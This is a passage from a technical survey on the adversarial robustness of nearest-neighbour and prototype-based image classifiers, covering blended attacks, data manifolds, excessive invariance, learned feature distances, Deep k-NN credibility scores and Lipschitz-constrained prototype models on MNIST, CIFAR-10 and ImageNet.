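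Now suppose that the attack is on a 1-NN classifier and the neighbours come from its stored images. Let z be the original image, and let the smallest change be t(wⱼ − wᵢ), as in the case of a single wall. The attacked image is equally far from wᵢ and wⱼ, and no stored image is closer, so both are among the 50 neighbours. The subspace therefore contains the directions wᵢ − z and wⱼ − z. But

t(wⱼ − wᵢ) = t(wⱼ − z) − t(wᵢ − z),

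so it contains the whole change, and the measured distance to the manifold is exactly zero. This would happen whatever the true manifold looked like. On the circle, the line through the two prototypes passes through (0.5, 0.5), so the method would give a distance of 0 instead of 0.293. The same problem arises when several right-class images determine the change, provided they are all among the 50 neighbours.

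Measuring the distance to the single closest stored image can create the opposite bias. An attack on a 1-NN classifier usually moves the input away from its closest stored image, so this distance tends to rise even if the input never leaves the manifold. If the data lay on the straight segment between the two prototypes, the attacked point would be on the manifold but 0.707 from each prototype.

Using neighbours that the classifier has not stored would remove the exact circularity, but a flat subspace would still be a poor detector of blends. This includes the subspace of principal components, or directions of greatest variation, that Xiao and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. An image's residual is the part of it that lies outside the subspace, and the residual of an average of two images is the average of their residuals. The average therefore cannot be further from the subspace than both originals.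 If the two residuals are equally long and unrelated, the average is 71% as far from the subspace as either original. By this measure, an equal blend of a 4 and a 9 could look more natural than a real digit.

Xiao and colleagues computed separate directions for each class. This helps somewhat because the strokes of a 9 may lie partly outside the subspace fitted to 4s, so a blend of a 4 and a 9 would have a larger residual. But a natural 9 would also have a larger residual, so the measure does not distinguish an image that has left the manifold from one that has only changed class.

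Generative models can represent curved manifolds, so they can in principle detect averages of real images. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, a 2019 paper, tested this by computing the likelihood of images along the straight line between two real ones. On MNIST, the likelihood dropped partway along the line, and the model accepted all the intermediate images as real in only 0.5% of cases. On CIFAR-10, the averages had a slightly higher mean likelihood than the real photographs, and every one passed a threshold that only 78.6% of real test photographs passed.

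*Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) later found the opposite for photographs. It tested a different kind of generative model on 500 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, and the likelihood generally dipped between the two images in a pair. How likely an average appears therefore depends on the model as well as on the image. A model can also assign high likelihood to images unlike anything in its training data. *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (2019) found that a model trained on CIFAR photographs gave handwritten 1s from MNIST a higher probability than most of the photographs.

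Another option is to search for the closest image that a generator can produce. Stutz and colleagues trained a generator for each class and found that some of its images, such as an irregular A, were not strictly on the true manifold. A single generator for all the digits has a further problem if small changes to its input always make small changes to its output. As the input moves from one that produces a 4 to one that produces a 9, the output passes through intermediate images. If the real classes are separate, some of those images are not digits, and a blend close to one of them would wrongly appear to be on the manifold.

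For MNIST, both the trained discriminator and the likelihood test suggest that averages of two digits usually lie off the manifold. Neither experiment tested images produced by attacks on k-NN or LVQ classifiers. Those images often contain less of the second digit than an average does, and how far they lie from the manifold is still unknown.

### Blends that people would also hesitate over

A blend that lay on the manifold would have a true label, so Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example as one that the classifier mislabels even though its original class is still the most probable. Suppose an attack blends a 4 with a 9 and the classifier labels the result 9. If the image is still most probably a 4, the classifier has made an ordinary mistake on a realistic image, but if it is now most probably a 9, the classifier is right and the attack has changed the class. Showing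 that an attack stays on the manifold therefore does not by itself show that the classifier is good.

If the blend is off the data manifold, it may have no correct label. Tramèr and colleagues allow for this by adding a "garbage class" for images that people cannot label. The smallest attack on a prototype classifier ends at a point equally close to a right-class and a wrong-class prototype. If a person would also be torn between the two classes at that point, it is hard to call the classifier's behaviour an error, but standard robust accuracy still counts the input as a failure.

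People's labels for altered digits show that both kinds of case occur. In the pixel-copying experiment of Tramèr and colleagues, people gave 55 of the 100 images a new label and 34 the original one, and reached no consensus on the other 11. By contrast, all the labellers agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits.

*Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (2022) describes an experiment in which people see an averaged image, learn which two classes went into it, and estimate the mixing weight. If perception followed the pixels, their estimates would match the true weights. Asking the same question about images on the way from a 4 to a 9 would show how much of the 9 it takes before people stop seeing a 4. A classifier is too sensitive if it switches earlier than people do, and not sensitive enough if it switches later.

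### When the class changes and the label does not

A classifier is excessively invariant if it keeps the same label when the true class changes. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this with invertible networks, which turn an image into a list of numbers and can recover the image from them. Only a few of the numbers, one per class, determine the label. The researchers combined those numbers from one image with the rest from another, then ran the network backwards. On MNIST and ImageNet, the resulting images looked like the second image, but the network gave them exactly the same class scores as the first.

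The same researchers added to each MNIST training image a single pixel whose position revealed the digit. A standard network made no errors on the training images but mislabelled 74% of test digits that lacked this pixel. It had learned to rely on the pixel and largely ignore the digit. A 1-NN classifier using pixel distances could not depend on one pixel this heavily, because a single pixel adds at most 1 to the squared distance between two images. Two images at a distance of 6 have a squared distance of 36.

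A different reason prototype classifiers can be too invariant is that they give every pixel the same importance, while people attend to the strokes that distinguish one digit from another. Suppose an image of a 4 is at distance 6 from the closest 4 prototype and 8 from the closest 9 prototype. Drawing a line of eight white pixels across the top turns it into a 9 for a human reader. If those pixels are black in the original image and the 4 prototype but white in the 9 prototype, the squared distance to the 4 prototype rises from 36 to 44, and the squared distance to the 9 prototype falls from 64 to 56. The 4 prototype is still closer, so the label does not change.

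Having few prototypes makes this insensitivity worse. With one prototype per digit, a GLVQ model ignores changes in at least 775 of the 784 dimensions. This keeps speckle out of the smallest attack, but the model may also miss a meaningful stroke.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a cleaner example, using the 500-dimensional concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues. The classifier estimates a point's radius from 490 coordinates and ignores the other ten. It classifies random test points almost perfectly. But an attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by enlarging only the ignored coordinates, and the classifier will still place it on the inner sphere. The moved point lies exactly on the data manifold, and no search for changes that flip the classifier's prediction would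 find this error.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested invariance on real digits with their own blends. They again matched each of 100 test images with a training image of another class, but this time they moved the test image's pixels towards those of the training image, within an L-infinity limit. The attack used no information about any classifier. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. The table shows how often people agreed on a new label for the altered images.

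| Largest change to a pixel | Automatic blends | Changes made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Models built to resist attacks often missed these changes. On the images that people had relabelled at the 0.4 limit, an undefended network matched the new labels 51% of the time, compared with 18% for ABS, 16% for a network adversarially trained at 0.3, and 8% for Binary ABS. Binary ABS rounds every pixel to black or white, which helps to explain its low score. Jacobsen and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that this rounding can make a 1 and a 4 identical if the extra strokes of the 4 are a dark enough grey.

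Even a certificate does not prevent this failure. One network was proven to label at least 87% of test digits correctly under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic blends at that limit, it kept the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, its label matched people's 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the label stays the same, even when people think it should change. Certificates for prototype classifiers have the same limitation, because some changes within the L-infinity limit of 0.3 that Voráček and Hein used turn one digit into another.

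Ordinary test accuracy may not reveal excessive invariance because datasets such as MNIST contain few of the images that would expose it. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a two-class problem. The true class is the sign of a feature x₁, which is always ½ or −½. A second feature x₂ is always 1 or −1, and in the cleaned-up dataset its sign nearly always matches that of x₁. A classifier that uses only x₂ is accurate and withstands any L-infinity change of up to 0.99, although a change of just over ½ can reverse the true class. They suggest that the number of bright pixels in MNIST may be a feature of this kind, because it predicts the digit 8 fairly well. Adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training made networks' labels match people's more often, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

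### Class spacing, flatness and the position of the boundary

The length of the smallest change does carry some information about how far apart the classes are. Let r be this length for a 1-NN classifier, a the distance from the input to the closest stored image of the right class, and b the distance to the closest one of a wrong class. Moving the input all the way to that wrong-class image would change the label, so r is at most b. The hypothesis margin, (b − a)/2, is at most r. Together these give

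r ≤ b ≤ 2r + a.

If a correctly labelled digit is at distance 5 from the nearest stored image of its own class, and the smallest change that alters its predicted label has size 1.5, then the nearest image of another class must be between 5 and 8 away. This holds whether or not the attacked image looks like a blend. The result is of limited use, because anyone with the stored images can compute that distance directly. For an LVQ model, the distance is to a learned prototype, which may not resemble any real image.

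The evidence for flatness is weaker, because flat surfaces can also classify curved data. For example, if two classes lie on circles in two parallel planes, the planes separate them perfectly even though each manifold is a circle. Saralajew and colleagues inferred that the MNIST manifold is almost flat because GTLVQ reached 95% accuracy with one 12-dimensional flat surface per digit. That accuracy shows only that most images are closer to their own digit's surface than to the other nine. The images may not fill that surface, and a point between two surfaces may not be a natural image.

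The firmest conclusions are about the classifier's own boundary. The smallest change that alters the classifier's label, if computed exactly, shows where that boundary is closest to the input and which stored images put it there. It can therefore reveal a mislabelled example or a region with too few prototypes. Comparing the classifier's boundary with the one people draw requires a second search, for the smallest change that alters the label people give.

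## What happens when distances are measured in learned features

Pixel distance works badly on photographs, so researchers often let a classifier learn its own measure of distance. The smallest change that fools the classifier still depends on differences between stored examples, but the learned distance magnifies some parts of those differences and shrinks others. The change can then be much smaller when measured in pixels, and look more like noise than a blend of examples.

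### A learned linear distance

The simplest learned distance multiplies images by a matrix Ω before comparing them:

d(x, w) = ‖Ω(x − w)‖.

Generalized matrix LVQ, or matrix LVQ for short, learns Ω along with the prototypes by lowering the GLVQ loss. The boundary between two prototypes is still flat, because the squared term cancels as it does with plain L2 distance. But its normal is now

ΩᵀΩ(wⱼ − wᵢ),

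where Ωᵀ is Ω with its rows and columns swapped. The smallest L2 change is a multiple of this vector, with length c / ‖ΩᵀΩ(wⱼ − wᵢ)‖. Here c is half the difference between the squared learned distances from z to wⱼ and from z to wᵢ.

The matrix Ω appears twice because it multiplies both the difference between the prototypes and the attacker's change. If Ω multiplies one pixel by 10 and leaves the rest unchanged, that pixel's part of the change grows a hundredfold relative to the others.

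For example, the three-pixel prototypes w₁ = (1, 0, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1, 0.1) differ only slightly in the third pixel. With plain L2 distance, the smallest change that moves the input z = (0.9, 0.2, 0) to the decision boundary has length 0.497 and falls mostly on the first two pixels. If Ω multiplies the third pixel by 10, the squared distances from z to the prototypes become 0.05 and 2.45, so c, half their difference, is 1.2. The normal to the boundary is now (−1, 1, 10), and the smallest change is (−0.012, 0.012, 0.118). With length 0.119, this change is about a quarter as long as before, and nearly all of it is in the third pixel.

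A blend would still fool this classifier. Adding 0.4 (w₂ − w₁) to z also reaches the boundary, but that change has length 0.567, almost five times the minimum.

Training can favour such a matrix. In the example, the relative distance μ(z) falls from −0.93 to −0.96, which lowers the loss, and the hypothesis margin in the learned distance rises from 0.49 to 0.67. So z looks safer by the classifier's own measure, even though a smaller pixel change is now enough to change its predicted class. This happens because Ω stretches some directions more than others. Multiplying all of Ω by the same number would affect neither μ nor the smallest pixel change that succeeds.

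This may explain why matrix LVQ was the weakest model in L2 in the 2019 tests by Saralajew and colleagues, with median changes of at most 0.6 on MNIST. Confirming this would require checking which directions the trained matrix stretched.

Matrix LVQ can also respond to pixels that never vary in training. Let w₂ be (0, 1, 0), so that the third pixel is black in both prototypes, and suppose Ω replaces the first pixel's value x₁ with x₁ − 10x₃. Training does not change this if the third pixel is also black in every training image. The normal is again (−1, 1, 10), and the smallest change that alters z's label has length 0.069. The classifier gives every image the same label as the linear rule x₁ − x₂ − 10x₃, the earlier example of a network's off-manifold sensitivity.

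### Neural networks as feature maps

A deep nearest-neighbour or prototype classifier replaces Ω with a neural network φ, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features. It then compares the features of images instead of their pixels. For a small change δ,

φ(z + δ) ≈ φ(z) + Jδ,

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of the features' slopes at z. So J plays the part of Ω, and the smallest change that crosses a nearby boundary is roughly a multiple of Jᵀ(φ(wⱼ) − φ(wᵢ)). The attacker mixes the stored examples' features, and the network determines what this looks like in pixels.

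A network must stretch some distances to separate similar images in its features. If two images of different classes are 2 apart in pixel space and 20 apart in feature space, the network must stretch distances at least tenfold somewhere on the line between them.

In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), Sitawarin and Wagner measured this stretching for several networks trained on MNIST. They classified each network's third-layer features by k-NN with k = 75, then attacked the resulting classifier. The table gives the largest factor by which a tiny change can grow, averaged over 1,000 test digits, and the average L2 change that fooled the classifier.

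| Features | Largest stretch | Accuracy without attack | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 1 | 94.6% | 3.14 |
| Plain network | 26.2 | 98.7% | 2.11 |
| Network trained to cluster each class | 37.8 | 99.4% | 1.71 |
| Autoencoder | 1.5 | 95.1% | 3.07 |
| Variational autoencoder | 2.1 | 96.8% | 2.09 |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.8 | 97.3% | 3.04 |

The network trained to cluster each class had the most accurate features but the least robust. It also had the largest stretch, as one would expect if it separates similar digits by changing its features abruptly. However, the largest stretch alone does not predict robustness, because it does not account for how far apart the classes are in the features. The variational autoencoder stretched changes far less than the plain network, but k-NN was about equally easy to fool on both sets of features.

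The values in the last column are probably all too high, because the attack was a simplified form of the guide-sample method from earlier that year, and later work showed that this method overshoots.

On CIFAR-10, k-NN made an ordinary network less robust, lowering the average change needed to cause an error from 0.21 to 0.14. With an adversarially trained network, k-NN appeared to raise the average from 1.24 to 2.30, but this comparison is unreliable because Sitawarin and Wagner used a weaker kind of attack on the k-NN version than on the network itself.

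### Deep k-NN and its credibility score

Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel proposed Deep k-NN in 2018 to make neural networks more robust and easier to interpret. It finds an input's nearest neighbours at every layer of a trained network and counts their labels across all layers. With four layers and 75 neighbours per layer, it uses 300 neighbours to classify each image.

Deep k-NN also gives each prediction a credibility score. The method sets aside some labelled examples for calibration and counts how many neighbours of each have a different label. For a new image, it counts the neighbours whose labels differ from the predicted class. Credibility is the share of calibration examples with at least as many mismatched neighbours. A score of 0.03 means that only 3% of calibration examples had at least as many. Attacked images should score low because their neighbours have a mix of labels,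 so the classifier can reject them.

Papernot and McDaniel tested Deep k-NN with an attack that moves an image's first-layer features towards those of one image from another class, on the assumption that the features in later layers will then match too. Sitawarin and Wagner instead attacked all the layers at once, using many images from the target class. With L-infinity changes of up to 0.2 on MNIST, Deep k-NN's accuracy was 88.9% under the older attack and 17.4% under the new one. At 0.3, the new attack reduced accuracy to zero.

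In one detailed example, an attack makes the classifier label 6s as 5s. The attacked images' neighbours in the first layer are mostly still 6s, but almost all their neighbours in the last layer are 5s. A small change to an image can therefore leave most of its early-layer neighbours in the original class while replacing nearly all its neighbours deeper in the network.

A credibility threshold of 0.1 caught most of these attacks but also rejected many ordinary digits, which lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 98.8% to 91.2%. Of the successful attacks, 28% at 0.2 and 43% at 0.3 still passed, although the attack was not designed to raise credibility.

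The 2020 attack by Sitawarin and Wagner found smaller changes. They applied it to Deep k-NN, to k-NN on a single layer, and to a scheme by Abhimanyu Dubey and colleagues that combines features from several layers and compresses them before searching for neighbours. The table gives the average L2 change over 100 MNIST digits for each classifier. The figures for the networks alone come from a standard gradient attack instead.

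| Classifier | Using a plain network | Using an adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1.40 | 2.83 |
| Deep k-NN, all layers | 1.75 | 2.46 |
| k-NN on one layer | 1.52 | 2.30 |
| Dubey and colleagues' scheme | 1.26 | 2.40 |

Deep k-NN was somewhat harder to fool than the plain network it used, but easier to fool than k-NN on raw pixels, which required an average change of 2.19. Adding any of the three schemes to the adversarially trained network lowered the average change needed to fool it, though it slightly raised accuracy on clean digits. Most of the robustness in this comparison therefore came from the network's training rather than the nearest-neighbour vote.

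Dubey and colleagues designed their scheme for photographs, using features from networks trained on ImageNet and searching a database of more than a billion images. The scheme classifies an image by averaging the network's predictions for its neighbours instead of counting the neighbours' labels. Sitawarin and Wagner tested only a small MNIST version that weighted the neighbours equally, so they did not conclude that the full system would fail. But there is no geometric reason to expect a larger database to help by itself. If small pixel changes can move the features far enough, an attacker can reach the neighbourhood of another class however many images the system stores.

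Attacks on Deep k-NN needed more visible changes to get a high credibility score. The smallest changes had very low credibility, so Sitawarin and Wagner also searched for changes that would leave an input with nearly all its neighbours in the target class. Requiring about 98% of neighbours to be in that class raised the average change from 1.75 to 3.39, with a credibility of at least 0.275. Requiring all of them to be raised the average to 4.03 and gave the maximum credibility of 1. Sitawarin and Wagner report that changes of about this size were clearly visible and contained recognisable features of the target class.

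One likely reason is that the first layer's features are still close to pixels. An attacker who needs the first-layer neighbours to come from the target class too cannot rely on the later layers to magnify a faint change. The attacked image also has to go well past the decision boundary, which requires a stronger blend in any classifier. The figure of 4.03 is only an upper bound, and Sitawarin and Wagner acknowledge that a better attack might achieve full credibility with a less visible change.

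Here too, the choice of norm affected how the attacked images looked. In the 2019 tests, L2 attacks often changed meaningful strokes, such as the line that distinguishes a 6 from a 5. L-infinity attacks usually spread the change over the whole image without altering what it appeared to show.

### Prototypes in a perceptual distance

For photographs, Voráček and Hein used a distance called LPIPS, which matches people's judgements of similarity better than pixel distance does. LPIPS passes both images through AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose weights stay fixed. At each position in each layer, it scales the list of feature values to length 1. The distance between the images is the L2 distance between these scaled features, with each layer weighted according to its size.

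This is an ordinary L2 distance in feature space, so the formulas for flat boundaries and lower bounds still apply. Voráček and Hein also proved larger safe radii by using two facts about AlexNet's features: the values are never negative, and each scaled list of values has a fixed L2 norm. An attacker can only produce features that meet both conditions, so points that violate either one pose no threat. The certificate is still conservative, because many of the remaining points don't correspond to any image.

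On CIFAR-10, the LPIPS-based prototype classifier had 80.3% accuracy without an attack, compared with 49.2% for the best pixel-based prototype model in the same paper. At the LPIPS radius tested, its certified accuracy was 40.5% and its accuracy under attack was 70.3%. An adversarially trained network from earlier work on LPIPS had 71.6% accuracy without an attack and 9.8% under one.

These guarantees did not carry over to pixel changes. Attacks produced the following accuracies:

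| Largest L-infinity change | Accuracy | Largest L2 change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 49% | 0.14 | 51% |
| 2/255 | 23% | 0.25 | 29% |
| 4/255 | 2% | 0.5 | 5% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 1 | 0% |

Under attacks with an L2 limit of 0.25, GLVQ on raw pixels keeps 37.9% accuracy, compared with 29% for the perceptual model, even though the raw-pixel model is more than 30 percentage points less accurate on clean images. The perceptual distance made the classifier much more accurate on clean images but also easier to fool with small pixel changes.

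The certificate is correct, but it covers only images that are close in LPIPS distance. AlexNet can turn a change of 8/255 per pixel, which is hard to see, into a large LPIPS distance. The scaling step may contribute, because dividing small feature vectors by their length magnifies any change to them. A distance can therefore match human judgments of ordinary image pairs and still be unreliable for images designed by an attacker.

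### Prototypes for parts of an image

ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares parts of an image with prototypes of parts, such as a bird's beak or wing. A network produces a grid of features, one list for each region of the image. For each prototype, ProtoPNet finds the region whose features are closest and converts the squared distance d² into a similarity score,

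log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a small constant. A weighted sum of these scores gives the score for each class. To explain its answer, the system can show the user which region matched which prototype.

An attacker can target either the label or the explanation in this design. To raise the score of a wrong class, the attacker only needs to bring one region close to one of that class's prototypes, and can choose whichever region is easiest. Because of the logarithm, similarity rises sharply when the match is very close. If ε is 0.0001, reducing d² from 1 to 0.01 raises the similarity from 0.7 to 4.6.

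If the network is highly sensitive, a faint change to the image could make a patch of background match a beak prototype without adding anything that looks like a beak. The explanation would then show a beak next to a patch of background. In a pixel-based prototype classifier, by contrast, the attacker has to add some of the prototype's strokes.

Khan and colleagues list ProtoPNet among the hybrid models whose robustness guarantees hold only in feature space. Because ProtoPNet adds up evidence from many prototypes, even a guarantee in feature space would need to bound the change in every similarity score. A guarantee for pixels would also need to bound how far pixel changes can move the features.

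### Limiting how far the features can move

A bound on the network's stretching turns a guarantee in feature space into one for pixels. Suppose that, for every image x,

‖φ(x) − φ(z)‖ ≤ L ‖x − z‖,

so the network stretches distances from z by at most a factor of L. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Suppose also that the classifier gives the same label to every point within ε of φ(z) in feature space. Khan and colleagues prove that the whole system is then robust to pixel changes of size up to ε/L.

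The theorem holds because any x within ε/L of z has features within L × ε/L = ε of φ(z), so its label stays the same. In the three-pixel example where Ω multiplies the third pixel by 10, L is 10 and the hypothesis margin is 0.67, so the theorem guarantees robustness up to 0.067. This is a little over half the true minimum of 0.119.

A small L does not help on its own, because a network that shrinks all its features also shrinks ε. Sitawarin and Wagner had already run into this problem in 2019, when they combined 1-NN with a network designed never to stretch L2 distances. Since L was 1, the hypothesis margin in the features was also a certified radius in pixels. On MNIST, the network raised accuracy from 96.8% to 97.5%, but it also shrank the distances between classes, so the average certified radius fell from 0.96 for raw pixels to 0.39 for the network's narrowest layer.

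Khan and colleagues use a cheaper method that does not guarantee the bound. For each training image x, they add random noise to make a copy y, then add a penalty to the loss whenever

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² > L² ‖x − y‖².

After training the network this way, they freeze it and learn one GLVQ prototype per class. The prototypes are images, so people can view them. To compare a prototype with an input, the network converts both into features, and the distance is measured between those features.

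The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along the gradient and brings the image back within the limit on total change after each one. On MNIST, with L-infinity changes of up to 0.20, the new prototype model kept 52.9% accuracy, while all models trained without the penalty fell to almost zero. The average L2 change needed to fool GLVQ rose from 1.57 to 2.93 with the penalty.

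Under L-infinity attacks, pixel-based prototypes and the adversarially trained network from the 2019 tests do better on this dataset, even at the larger limit of 0.3. Deep features are attractive mainly because they are accurate on photographs, but the penalty helped less consistently there. On CIFAR-10, the penalty improved robustness to PGD but reduced clean accuracy from 79.2% to 76.5%. The average L2 change needed was 0.194 with or without it. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the average rose from 0.387 to 0.414, a difference within the variation between training runs.

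These results are empirical because the trained networks do not satisfy the condition in the theorem. Khan and colleagues set L to 0.032, but 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 exceeded it. On Imagenette, raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 100 lowered the violation rate from 98% to 13%, but it also lowered accuracy from 76% to 31%.

Even if every sampled pair had passed, this would not prove the bound, because random noise rarely points in the direction that a network stretches most. The average stretch on MNIST was 0.028, just under the target of 0.032. But a linear map from 784 pixels to 16 features, the same dimensions as this network, has a largest stretch at least √784/√16 = 7 times its average stretch over random directions. So if the network is roughly linear around each image, its largest stretch is on average at least 7 × 0.028 = 0.196, about six times the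 target. Using 0.032 in the theorem would then overstate the safe radius at least sixfold.

The penalty may still make attacks harder. Most random noise leaves the data manifold, so a network that responds less to noise should also be less sensitive to the off-manifold changes that attackers exploit. The size of this effect is uncertain because Khan and colleagues started PGD from only one random point per image and did not use AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's stronger set of attacks. They also describe an early mistake in which they included the training penalty in the quantity the attack maximised. This weakened the attack and made the model look much more robust than it was.

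### Distance-based output layers

A milder change keeps an ordinary network and replaces only its last layer. The usual last layer is fully connected and scores class y by the inner product of the features f with a weight vector, often plus a constant. A distance-based layer gives each class y a centre c_y and chooses the class whose centre is closest to f.

These rules are more alike than they seem. Expanding the squared distance gives

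−‖f − c_y‖² = 2⟨f, c_y⟩ − ‖c_y‖² − ‖f‖².

The squared distance from an input's features to a class centre c_y includes the squared length of the feature vector, which is the same for every class and so cannot affect which class is chosen. A distance layer with one centre per class therefore gives exactly the same labels as a fully connected layer with weights 2c_y and constants −‖c_y‖². If the features and centres are fixed, the smallest input change that fools one layer also fools the other. Any gain in robustness has to come from how training places the centres and features.

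Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, argues that the distance rule itself is more robust because its scores change by a smaller proportion when the features change. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the features were on average 67 degrees from the right class's weight vector and 90 degrees from those of the wrong classes. Inner products with the wrong classes' weight vectors were therefore close to zero, so a small change could alter them by a large proportion. But the label depends on differences between scores, not on proportional changes. If a wrong class's score doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 while the right class scores 10, the label stays the same.

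The position of the centres can still matter. On the same frozen MNIST features, without the Lipschitz penalty, Khan and colleagues needed an average L2 change of 1.57 to fool a GLVQ layer and 0.91 to fool a fully connected one. Both layers have flat boundaries in feature space, so the difference may arise because GLVQ placed its boundaries further from the digits. The comparison would be more convincing if they had also rewritten the GLVQ layer as a fully connected one and attacked that, since the form of the scores can affect how well a gradient attack works.

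In Wang's tests, replacing the last layer of an adversarially trained ImageNet model with a plain distance layer lowered robust accuracy from 58.3% to 55.1%. Wang's proposed module does better by combining two kinds of centre. One is a running average for each class over the training data. The other comes from the current batch of images, grouped by the original fully connected layer's predictions.

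Because these groups change abruptly when a prediction changes, gradients through the module are unreliable. Wang therefore attacked the original layer and a smoothed version of the module, then tested the resulting images on the real module. Wang also used an attack that needs no gradients. These precautions are sensible, but a more direct attack might still find failures that Wang's attacks missed. The centres also depend on the batch, so an image's label can depend on the other images in the same batch.

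In *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025) train the prototypes and the network together. They score classes by inner product but keep all prototypes at the same length, so the prototype with the largest inner product is also the nearest. The loss pulls features towards their class's prototype and pushes each prototype away from the nearest other prototype. They use attacked images to help train the network, but update the prototypes using only clean images.

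The table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, from the two studies. For Wang, it shows selected models before and after adding the module. For Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues, it shows their own method and the most robust comparison method.

| Study | Dataset | L-infinity limit | Without prototypes | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 49.0 | 49.2 |
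| Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 25.7 | 25.4 |
| Wang, least robust model | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 58.0 | 63.6 |
| Wang, most robust model | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| Wang, most robust model | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 42.7 | 43.1 |
| Wang, ablation model | ImageNet | 4/255 | 58.3 | 60.6 |

Across the models Wang tested, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points. The largest gain came with a fall in clean accuracy from 85.3% to 82.8%. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues used AutoAttack and found almost no gain in robustness, but their method's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.6%, against 81.4% for the comparison method. In both studies, adversarial training provided most of the robustness.

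Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues also measured how well each method separated the classes in feature space. On CIFAR-10, the average angle between a class's prototype and the nearest other prototype was 95 degrees, compared with 74 degrees between the corresponding weight vectors of a standard adversarially trained network. Yet the prototype network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was only 49.2%, compared with 48.2% for the standard one. A network with no adversarial training had an angle of 82 degrees and a robust accuracy of zero. Wide separation in feature space gives little protection if small pixel changes can move an image's features across the gap.
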